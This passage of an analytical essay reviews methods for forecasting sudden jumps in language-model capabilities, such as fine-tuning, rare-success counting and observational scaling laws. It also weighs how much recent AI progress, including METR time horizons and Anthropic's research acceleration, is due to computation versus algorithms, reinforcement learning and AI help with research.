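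Their hardest case was four-digit addition. They trained a one-layer transformer on between 144 and 1,008 example sums, and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The break came at about 415 examples, but the formula extrapolated accurately only when the fit included results from at least 720. To test whether noise was the cause, they repeated the fit on perfectly smooth data generated from the fitted formula, and it still needed points up to about 415. Even with unlimited runs, a forecaster would have needed results from almost up to the break to predict what came after it.

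### Approaching a break from several directions

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) lets several quantities vary at once, including model size, dataset size, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. A break is then a boundary instead of a single point. For example, on a graph with model size on one axis and training steps on the other, the boundary is a line.

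Their formula gave the best extrapolation on 14 of 23 image tasks (61%) and 8 of 9 language tasks (89%). In both groups the runner-up was a simplified version of the same formula, which makes the comparison less impressive than it sounds. The standard formula for parameters and data never came first, and neither did an extension of it for repeated data.

The more relevant test used sparse parity, a version of the odd-or-even problem from the experiments on separate skills. The answer depended on 4 of the 40 bits, so there were 91,390 possible sets of bits. A simple network's loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps. The unified formula still accurately extrapolated the results, which were averaged over more than 100 runs per point.

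Caballero, Jaini and colleagues found, again using noise-free simulated data, that the formula extrapolates past a break only if the fitted points lie close enough to it. The relevant distance is the shortest one in any direction, such as model size or length of training, which could help developers. If training a small model for longer also reaches the break, a developer can find where it occurs for small models using little compute, then estimate where it will occur for larger ones. But the formula has many constants to fit, and averaging 100 runs of a large language model to reduce noise isn't feasible.

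### Counting very rare successes

Hu and colleagues used repeated sampling to detect very low success rates, and it is also a forecasting method. They sampled a model's answers to a question until one or two were correct, then divided the number of correct answers by the number of attempts.

Their accurate forecast on the programming test depended on fitting a separate curve to each question, since a model may master the easy questions before it makes visible progress on the hard ones. A single curve for the whole test predicted a success rate of 6.55%, when the true rate was 5.99%. For questions too hard to produce enough successes, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

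Hu and colleagues made this forecast before they trained the 2.4-billion-parameter model, so it is a real prediction, but it covered only a small increase in scale. They trained all their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew as the square of model size, and going from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters took 2.6 times as much compute.

The method works only when guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option test, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, which hides small improvements. The method also requires a way to check many answers quickly. A computer can check 100,000 short programs by running them, but experts could not grade that many attempts at a laboratory protocol.

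A more fundamental problem is that success rates can start to grow faster than early measurements imply, as they did on the tasks with unusual patterns. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several circuits (groups of components that carry out a procedure) that can each solve the task, and that its success rate depends mainly on the best one. They proved that, if so, a slow circuit can dominate in small models while a better one overtakes it in larger models.

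For example, suppose the success rate is e^(−8·N^(−0.1)) with one circuit and e^(−40·N^(−0.5)) with the other, where N is the model's size as a multiple of the smallest. The first circuit is better until N reaches about 56. A forecaster with models up to N = 10 would see only the first circuit's slow progress, from 0.03% to 0.17%, and would predict 1.8% at N = 1,000, where the second circuit would give 28%. Hu and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to their results but did not predict any in advance, and they say their evidence for the two-circuit explanation is superficial.

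### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues instead used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, so the jump happens in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, it happens in even weaker ones.

They describe the score on a task as

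score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss on ordinary text, B is the score before the jump, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. A sets how fast the score rises after that. With D fine-tuning examples, they model the starting point as

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The forecaster fine-tunes small models on different amounts of data, fits the constants, and then reduces D, the amount of data, to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives an estimate of the loss at which models will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

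The test used OpenLLaMA, a series of openly released models. Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints from the training run of the 3-billion-parameter model, which were all at or near chance on four tests. They then compared its predictions with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. To find how early the method worked, they removed the later checkpoints and repeated the fit:

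| Test | How far ahead the forecast succeeded (multiple of training compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 |

This is the best evidence that a forecaster can predict performance beyond a jump while the models' ordinary scores still show almost no sign of it. It is especially useful for MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where Snell and colleagues still found a jump when they measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answer.

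The multiples should not be taken too literally. One GSM8K forecast failed even though forecasts from both earlier and later checkpoints succeeded. All the fitted checkpoints came from a single training run, and Baherwani and colleagues found that models differing only in their random seed can acquire an ability at quite different times. The allowed error of 0.1 is also generous. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2, they calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 would take about 4.6 times as many parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 would correspond to a factor of two or three in model size, which is about as far ahead as the method can forecast. Many of the actual errors, however, were much smaller than 0.1.

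The LLaMA 2 forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that the models would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model with which to test the forecast, so it shows only that the method can be applied to harder tasks.

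Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the jump. It might speed up a change that further training would have produced anyway, or bring out an ability the model already has. They also suspect that fine-tuning will help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents. Such tasks are likely to involve many of the abilities that developers most want to forecast.

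### Inferring one score from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training models altogether. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. Three weighted combinations of those scores accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. They treat these three numbers, S, as a model's general capabilities, and relate them to a new task by

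ln(score/(1 − score)) = β·S + α

which gives an S-shaped curve. Within a family, S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but different families get different amounts of capability from the same compute.

Pooling model families fills the gaps between model sizes that can make a steep but smooth rise look like a jump. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formula to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest LLaMA 2 (8.4 × 10^22 operations) and tested it on 30 larger ones. The formula accurately predicted performance on two tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On two arithmetic tasks, too many of the smaller models were already nearly perfect, so Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by lowering the compute limit to a quarter of that amount. The predictions were still good, and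 much better than those from compute alone.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The formulas predicted the newer models' performance well, and because they were fixed in advance, nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results.

But the formula needs the new model's scores on the common benchmarks, so it could not have forecast what Llama 3.1 would be able to do before Meta trained it. To forecast from a planned amount of compute, a developer would first have to predict those scores using smaller models from the same family. The fit also relied on some models that scored slightly above chance on the new task. The method is therefore good at showing that a supposed jump is a steep curve, but less good at predicting an improvement that no model has begun to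 show.

Trends across public models can also partly reflect when developers released them, because newer models are more likely to have had further training on test tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier research in which such training made performance look more predictable.

### Which skills come first

If models always learned skills in the same order, the appearance of one skill would be a sign that another was near. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested this with 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word into capitals, and 38 that combine them, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. The study recorded when in training each model reached a fixed level of accuracy on each task. The orders were similar even though the models were trained on different data. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation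 between the orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The consistency largely disappeared when the study instead recorded when a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. Skills also depended on one another less strictly than one might expect. In 22 of 76 comparisons between a combined task and its components, the combined task appeared before at least one component. A missing component is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the combined ability is not yet present.

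The study also reconstructed how accuracy on a combined task had changed during training, without using the model's scores on that task over time. It compared the model's internal activity on the task with its activity on other tasks, and assumed that similar tasks had followed similar paths. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This method could not have forecast the ability before it appeared, because the internal activity came from prompts that the model had already answered correctly. It also used the other tasks' results from the same period of training.

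Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, made forecasts more clearly in advance, recording every prediction before the data existed. Howe used a known internal precursor of an ability to predict when that ability would appear in each training run. To measure false alarms, Howe also made 33 models that could not acquire the ability, because either the necessary data was missing or their architecture prevented it. In one public model, the precursor was present after a billion tokens of training, when the ability was still absent.

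The forecasts covered small models and abilities whose precursors researchers had already identified. This is a severe restriction because researchers have to work out how a model performs a task before they know what to look for, and they can't do that for an ability that no model yet has.

Proxy tasks, which are simpler tests whose scores correlate with a later ability, have a similar weakness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes attempts to use them and reports evidence that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also mentions rBridge, a method that weights parts of a small model's loss according to reasoning written by a leading model. This can help a developer who is catching up, but the developer of the leading model has no stronger model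 to use.

### Learning to forecast from past training runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy, whereas every method so far begins with a formula or a theory about what to measure. (This Hu is not the one who measured rare successes.) The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to a billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. It receives a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the rest of the accuracy curve.

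Given the first 20% of a new run, the network made predictions that were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. A standard S-shaped curve was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu, Pan and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network also did better than a formula with a break, and it worked on larger models and on tasks that were not in its training data. It identified the better of two training runs 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the S-shaped curve.

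It also produces a range for each forecast. These ranges were intended to contain the true accuracy 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time. A developer could use such a range to help decide whether to continue an expensive run.

The average error doesn't show how well the network foresees jumps, because it includes many tasks on which accuracy changes gradually or hardly at all. On MMLU, the network was off by 2.0 points, but predicting the average accuracy from past runs would have been off by only 3.9. About 90% of the network's advantage over the S-shaped curve came from using the accuracy curve so far, and the rest came from the token probabilities. A model that is still guessing has a flat accuracy curve, so the network probably has much less useful information in the cases where a forecast would be most useful.

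### How far ahead the forecasts reach

A result is much more convincing if the forecaster could not have known the answer. The table separates the forecasts on that basis.

| Method | How far ahead | Larger models or later results |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with a break, on four-digit addition | Not past the break until the data nearly reached it | Already available |
| Counting rare successes | 2.6 times the compute | Not yet trained |
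| Fine-tuning, on four tests | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Already available |
| Fine-tuning, on APPS | About 4.6 times the parameters | Never available |
| Inferring one score from others | Needs the new model's other scores | 30 models already available, 20 released afterwards |
| Learned predictor | Up to five times the training so far | Already available |

Only the rare-success method was tested by forecasting a larger model's score before that model was trained. Howe's predictions also came before the results, but they were about when an ability would appear during a training run. Held-out results are still good evidence, especially when a method works on many tasks. But researchers who already have the answers can try several versions of a method, and may report the one that worked best without intending to mislead anyone.

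The short reach of the fine-tuning forecasts matters for developers who test for dangerous abilities each time training compute has grown by a fixed factor. If the factor is ten, the forecasts would have to reach two to five times further than they did on the four tests. Only the MMLU forecast reached far enough for a factor of four. All but the CommonsenseQA forecast reached far enough for a factor of two, and that one fell just short. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, testing at every doubling takes seven rounds, compared with four at every quadrupling and two at every tenfold increase. More frequent testing can therefore substitute for better forecasts, at least if each round costs little compared with training.

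Developers can test a model before its training is finished. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes perform similarly at the same loss, even after fine-tuning, so an unfinished large model can stand in for a smaller finished one. A developer planning a run ten times larger than the last could pause to test the model at two, four and eight times the old compute. These tests would reveal a new ability soon after it appeared, even if nobody had foreseen it.

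Fine-tuning before each test would add a margin of safety. If a model still performs at chance on a dangerous task after fine-tuning on good examples, the same model with an ordinary prompt is probably further from being able to do it. For a model with openly released parameters, the fine-tuned result matters most, because anyone with enough skill and data can fine-tune it.

Testing only when compute has grown by a fixed factor can also miss new abilities, because they can appear without any increase in compute, as some did in the smaller version of PaLM. Developers should therefore also test after a substantial change in training data or methods.

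## How much of the recent rise in ability is due to computation

In a scaling study, researchers vary a model's size and training compute and keep nearly everything else fixed. A newly released model usually has more training compute than the last one, but it also has different data, better algorithms, more training after the first stage, and new tools such as a code interpreter. A graph of released models shows the combined effect of all these changes.

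Testing methods also change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that take many steps. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff choose each model's scaffold (the software that gives it tools and manages its work) and adjust it to remove spurious failures. This is a sensible way to find out what each model can do, but the scaffold may then account for part of any improvement.

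A change of setup can raise a model's score substantially without further training. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small interactive games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The answer also depends on which computation one counts. Developers use computation to train a model, to run it when it answers questions, and to do the experiments that lead to the next model.

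### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range of 4 to 6 times), or about 10,000-fold in total. It estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 1,500 times the training compute of GPT-3.

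If the scaling exponent is 1/6, the reducible loss falls by 24% each year for as long as compute grows fivefold a year. Returns to each extra operation diminish steeply, but progress over time can still be steady because developers buy many more operations each year.

Lu describes diminishing returns as a growing need for time, power and hardware, which developers can meet only if efficiency keeps doubling. Hardware efficiency alone has not kept up. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, while the cost of training grows 3.5-fold. Multiplied together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth.

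Two sources of this growth may run out soon. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and expects them to reach nine months by around 2027. Extending them further would make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5 times a year would fall to about 3.6. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Their share can't grow indefinitely, and the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

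So far, training compute has grown at a fairly constant rate, which could explain steady progress but not the recent acceleration. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

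### Reinforcement learning levels off

Reasoning models learn to work through a problem at length before answering. They do so mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to measure how performance grows with this kind of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

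R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, R0 is its starting value, and A is the ceiling on R. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the final recipe. With that value, a model has made 20% of the possible gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid, and 98% at eight times C_mid.

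Well past the midpoint, the gap below the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(-B), a power law like the one for loss. Halving the gap takes only about 1.4 times as much compute when B is 2, while halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much when b is 1/6. This shows why reinforcement learning can bring fast gains that end quickly. It doesn't show which kind of training makes better use of compute, because the two formulas describe different quantities.

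The curve can predict the later part of a training run well from the earlier part. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and performance over the next 50,000 closely matched the prediction. This test covered only a doubling of compute, and only mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. With an earlier recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, well outside the two-point margin estimated from repeated runs. With the final recipe, the same change made little difference to that model. Longer answers raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller model used.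 Developers can therefore often get past a plateau by changing something other than the amount of compute, but then the further gain isn't due to compute alone.

Expanding reinforcement learning also took little extra compute at first. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used only 3.75% as much compute for it as for the initial training on text (pretraining). From there, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises total compute by about a third, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5. For this reason, the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Popst similarly suggests in an online comment that the faster pace may be temporary because laboratories are expanding new methods from very low baselines.

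Gains have been largest where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics but is harder to use where success is not clearly defined. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This pattern fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused much of the recent rise, although tasks without a clear definition of success may also be harder for other reasons.

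### Computation spent on the answer

A reasoning model uses more computation per answer because it writes many more tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If pretraining compute grows fivefold a year, that is about 17 months of progress, though reasoning models cost much more to run.

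*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks where they had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this success rate has doubled about once a year since 2019. When METR lets models reason and use tools on software tasks, the equivalent length is many hours and doubles every few months.

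The tasks are too different for the ratio of these two figures to fairly measure what written reasoning adds. Still, models that must answer immediately have improved much more slowly, so a large part of the recent rise seems to depend on computation done while answering. More training made that computation useful, so it is hard to separate the contribution of training from that of computation while answering.

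The same caution applies to Epoch AI's figures of 14 and 6 points a year. Developers have put their best efforts into reasoning models since 2024, so the models without reasoning are probably a poor guide to what pretraining alone could have achieved. This makes it risky to attribute the 6 points to larger pretraining runs and the other 8 to reasoning.

### Algorithms that need scale

Forecasters often combine compute and algorithms into a single figure, effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as the factor by which a developer using an older model's algorithms would have had to increase compute to match a newer model. If the newer model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

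According to a 2024 estimate that Gundlach and colleagues discuss, better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute used grew about 10-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for 62% of the growth in effective compute. This calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

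That holds only if the old and new algorithms have the same scaling exponent. Suppose that the old design's reducible loss is a1·C^(-b1), the new design's is a2·C^(-b2), and the new one needs only C/f to match the old one at compute C. Setting the two losses equal gives

f = (a1/a2)^(1/b2) · C^(1 − b1/b2)

If b1 is 80% of b2, the saving grows as C^0.2, so it becomes 16 times larger when compute grows a millionfold.

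Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences by training small models. Most improvements to the transformer since 2017 saved less than half the compute each, and did not noticeably change the exponent. The move from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, to the transformer was different. It saved a factor of 7.9 at a high loss and 29 at a lower one, and their fitted curves imply much more at the scale of a large model:

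| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale (1.3 × 10^22 operations) |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Kaplan's rule for splitting compute to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that save the same at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, all the improvements together may have cut the computation needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

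This result undermines giving compute and algorithms separate shares of the growth. As a rough illustration, effective compute grew by a factor of 10 million times 3,360, or about 10.5 powers of ten. More compute with the old algorithms would have supplied 7 of these, and better algorithms at the old scale about 1.3. The other 2.2 required both. So computation was responsible for between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of the growth, depending on how much of that 2.2 is credited to it.

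The 352-fold figure rests on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and at 20 tokens per parameter it would take about 10^17 operations to train, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 scale. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs than transformers. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by only 25% either way, and the first two changes still accounted for most of the gain. They ran no experiments on training data, which may explain part of the remaining difference from the older estimate of 22,000.

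They also show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older design is used for comparison. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything new. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture-of-experts design needs about half as much compute as they do at every scale.

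The published breakdown stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning. Nobody has published a similar one for the years since. Increased computation was the largest single factor through 2023, but the later change of pace came from finding new uses for computation as well as from having more of it.

### The argument over diminishing returns

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall". They were partly talking about different things, since gains from pretraining could shrink while other methods kept overall progress going.

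Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought in 2025 that expanded reinforcement learning and larger training runs might bring very fast progress, with models succeeding at eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached that success rate on tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's, but none had produced a very large jump.

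This was evidence against both a halt and a sudden leap. Since then, pretraining loss has continued to fall with scale, as it did for Microsoft's largest model, and progress on long tasks has become faster. The sceptics were right that larger pretraining runs would not be enough to keep up the pace, but any who expected progress to stop as a result were wrong.

### One period, several shapes

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, not the time the model spends working. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success.

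The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and Greenblatt calculated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. The horizon's growth has therefore steepened even on a logarithmic axis, and the slowdown that some expected for 2026 has not appeared.

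The two endpoints alone imply a slightly slower rate. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one every 4.2 months. The difference is unsurprising given that the tasks changed in between.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its older set of tasks. METR (2026) also estimates that noise in the human completion times might inflate the best models' horizons enough that they should be reduced by 30%, though the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

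Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more suddenly. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The same progress can produce both patterns. For example, suppose a model's horizon, h, starts at one hour and doubles every 3.6 months. Suppose another test contains only eight-hour tasks, and the chance of success on each is 1/(1 + (8/h)^2). METR fits curves of this form, but the exponent of 2 is illustrative.

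| Months | Time horizon | Score on the eight-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2% |
| 3.6 | 2 hours | 6% |
| 7.2 | 4 hours | 20% |
| 10.8 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 14.4 | 16 hours | 80% |
| 18 | 32 hours | 94% |

The horizon is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the test score climbs from 6% to 80% in less than 11 months and then seems to slow down. A new benchmark is especially likely to show this pattern, because its makers usually choose tasks that current models fail.

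The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was steeper than the rises in the table. Going from 1% to 70.3% in eight months at the same rate of doubling would require an exponent of about 3.5. Alternatively, models may have improved faster at these games than at software. Either way, the rise isn't a jump with scale in the sense of the earlier studies, because nobody held the data, training and methods constant while increasing compute.

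Time horizons can also exaggerate or hide a change in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of a temperature scale. If that is right, whether progress looks sudden or steady depends as much on the measure as on the models.

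A forecast avoids part of this problem because whether a model beats it doesn't depend on how anyone draws the axis. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast was much too low. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the apparent jump in February was too uncertain to justify abandoning the trend. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction.

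### A model above the trend

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, brought more than eight months' worth of progress on a combined index in about two months. Epoch AI's index normally rises 14 points a year, so eight months of progress is about nine points and two months is about two. A combined index is less likely than a single benchmark to rise steeply just because a model has become able to answer one set of questions.

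Whether the recent rise was a jump or the start of a steeper trend depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes progress look faster throughout the recent period. The gap between GPT-3's two largest sizes caused a similar difficulty.

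It is also unclear how much of the rise was due to computation. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance, but did not give details. Without knowing the training compute of Mythos and its predecessors, outsiders can't tell whether Mythos was more capable than the trend predicts for its scale or just larger than expected.

### Why progress at Anthropic sped up

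Anthropic later let METR staff spend eleven weeks inside the company examining its research, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

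METR guesses that AI's help with research caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is very unsure of this share and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

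Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this account gives too little credit to computation. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labor and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles. The extra labor alone would have raised progress by only 46%, so on a logarithmic scale labor accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share attributes about 44% to AI, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

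The objection is plausible, but it rests on an inference about what Anthropic had reason to do. If research compute grew more slowly than AI's contribution to labor, AI's share would be larger. How to divide the credit is also a choice, as it is with algorithms that need scale, because Anthropic would have gained less from the extra compute without AI to help use it.

The division matters for Anthropic's safety policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that one of the policy's thresholds is crossed when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Tadepalli concludes that the result favors rules that limit the compute available for research.
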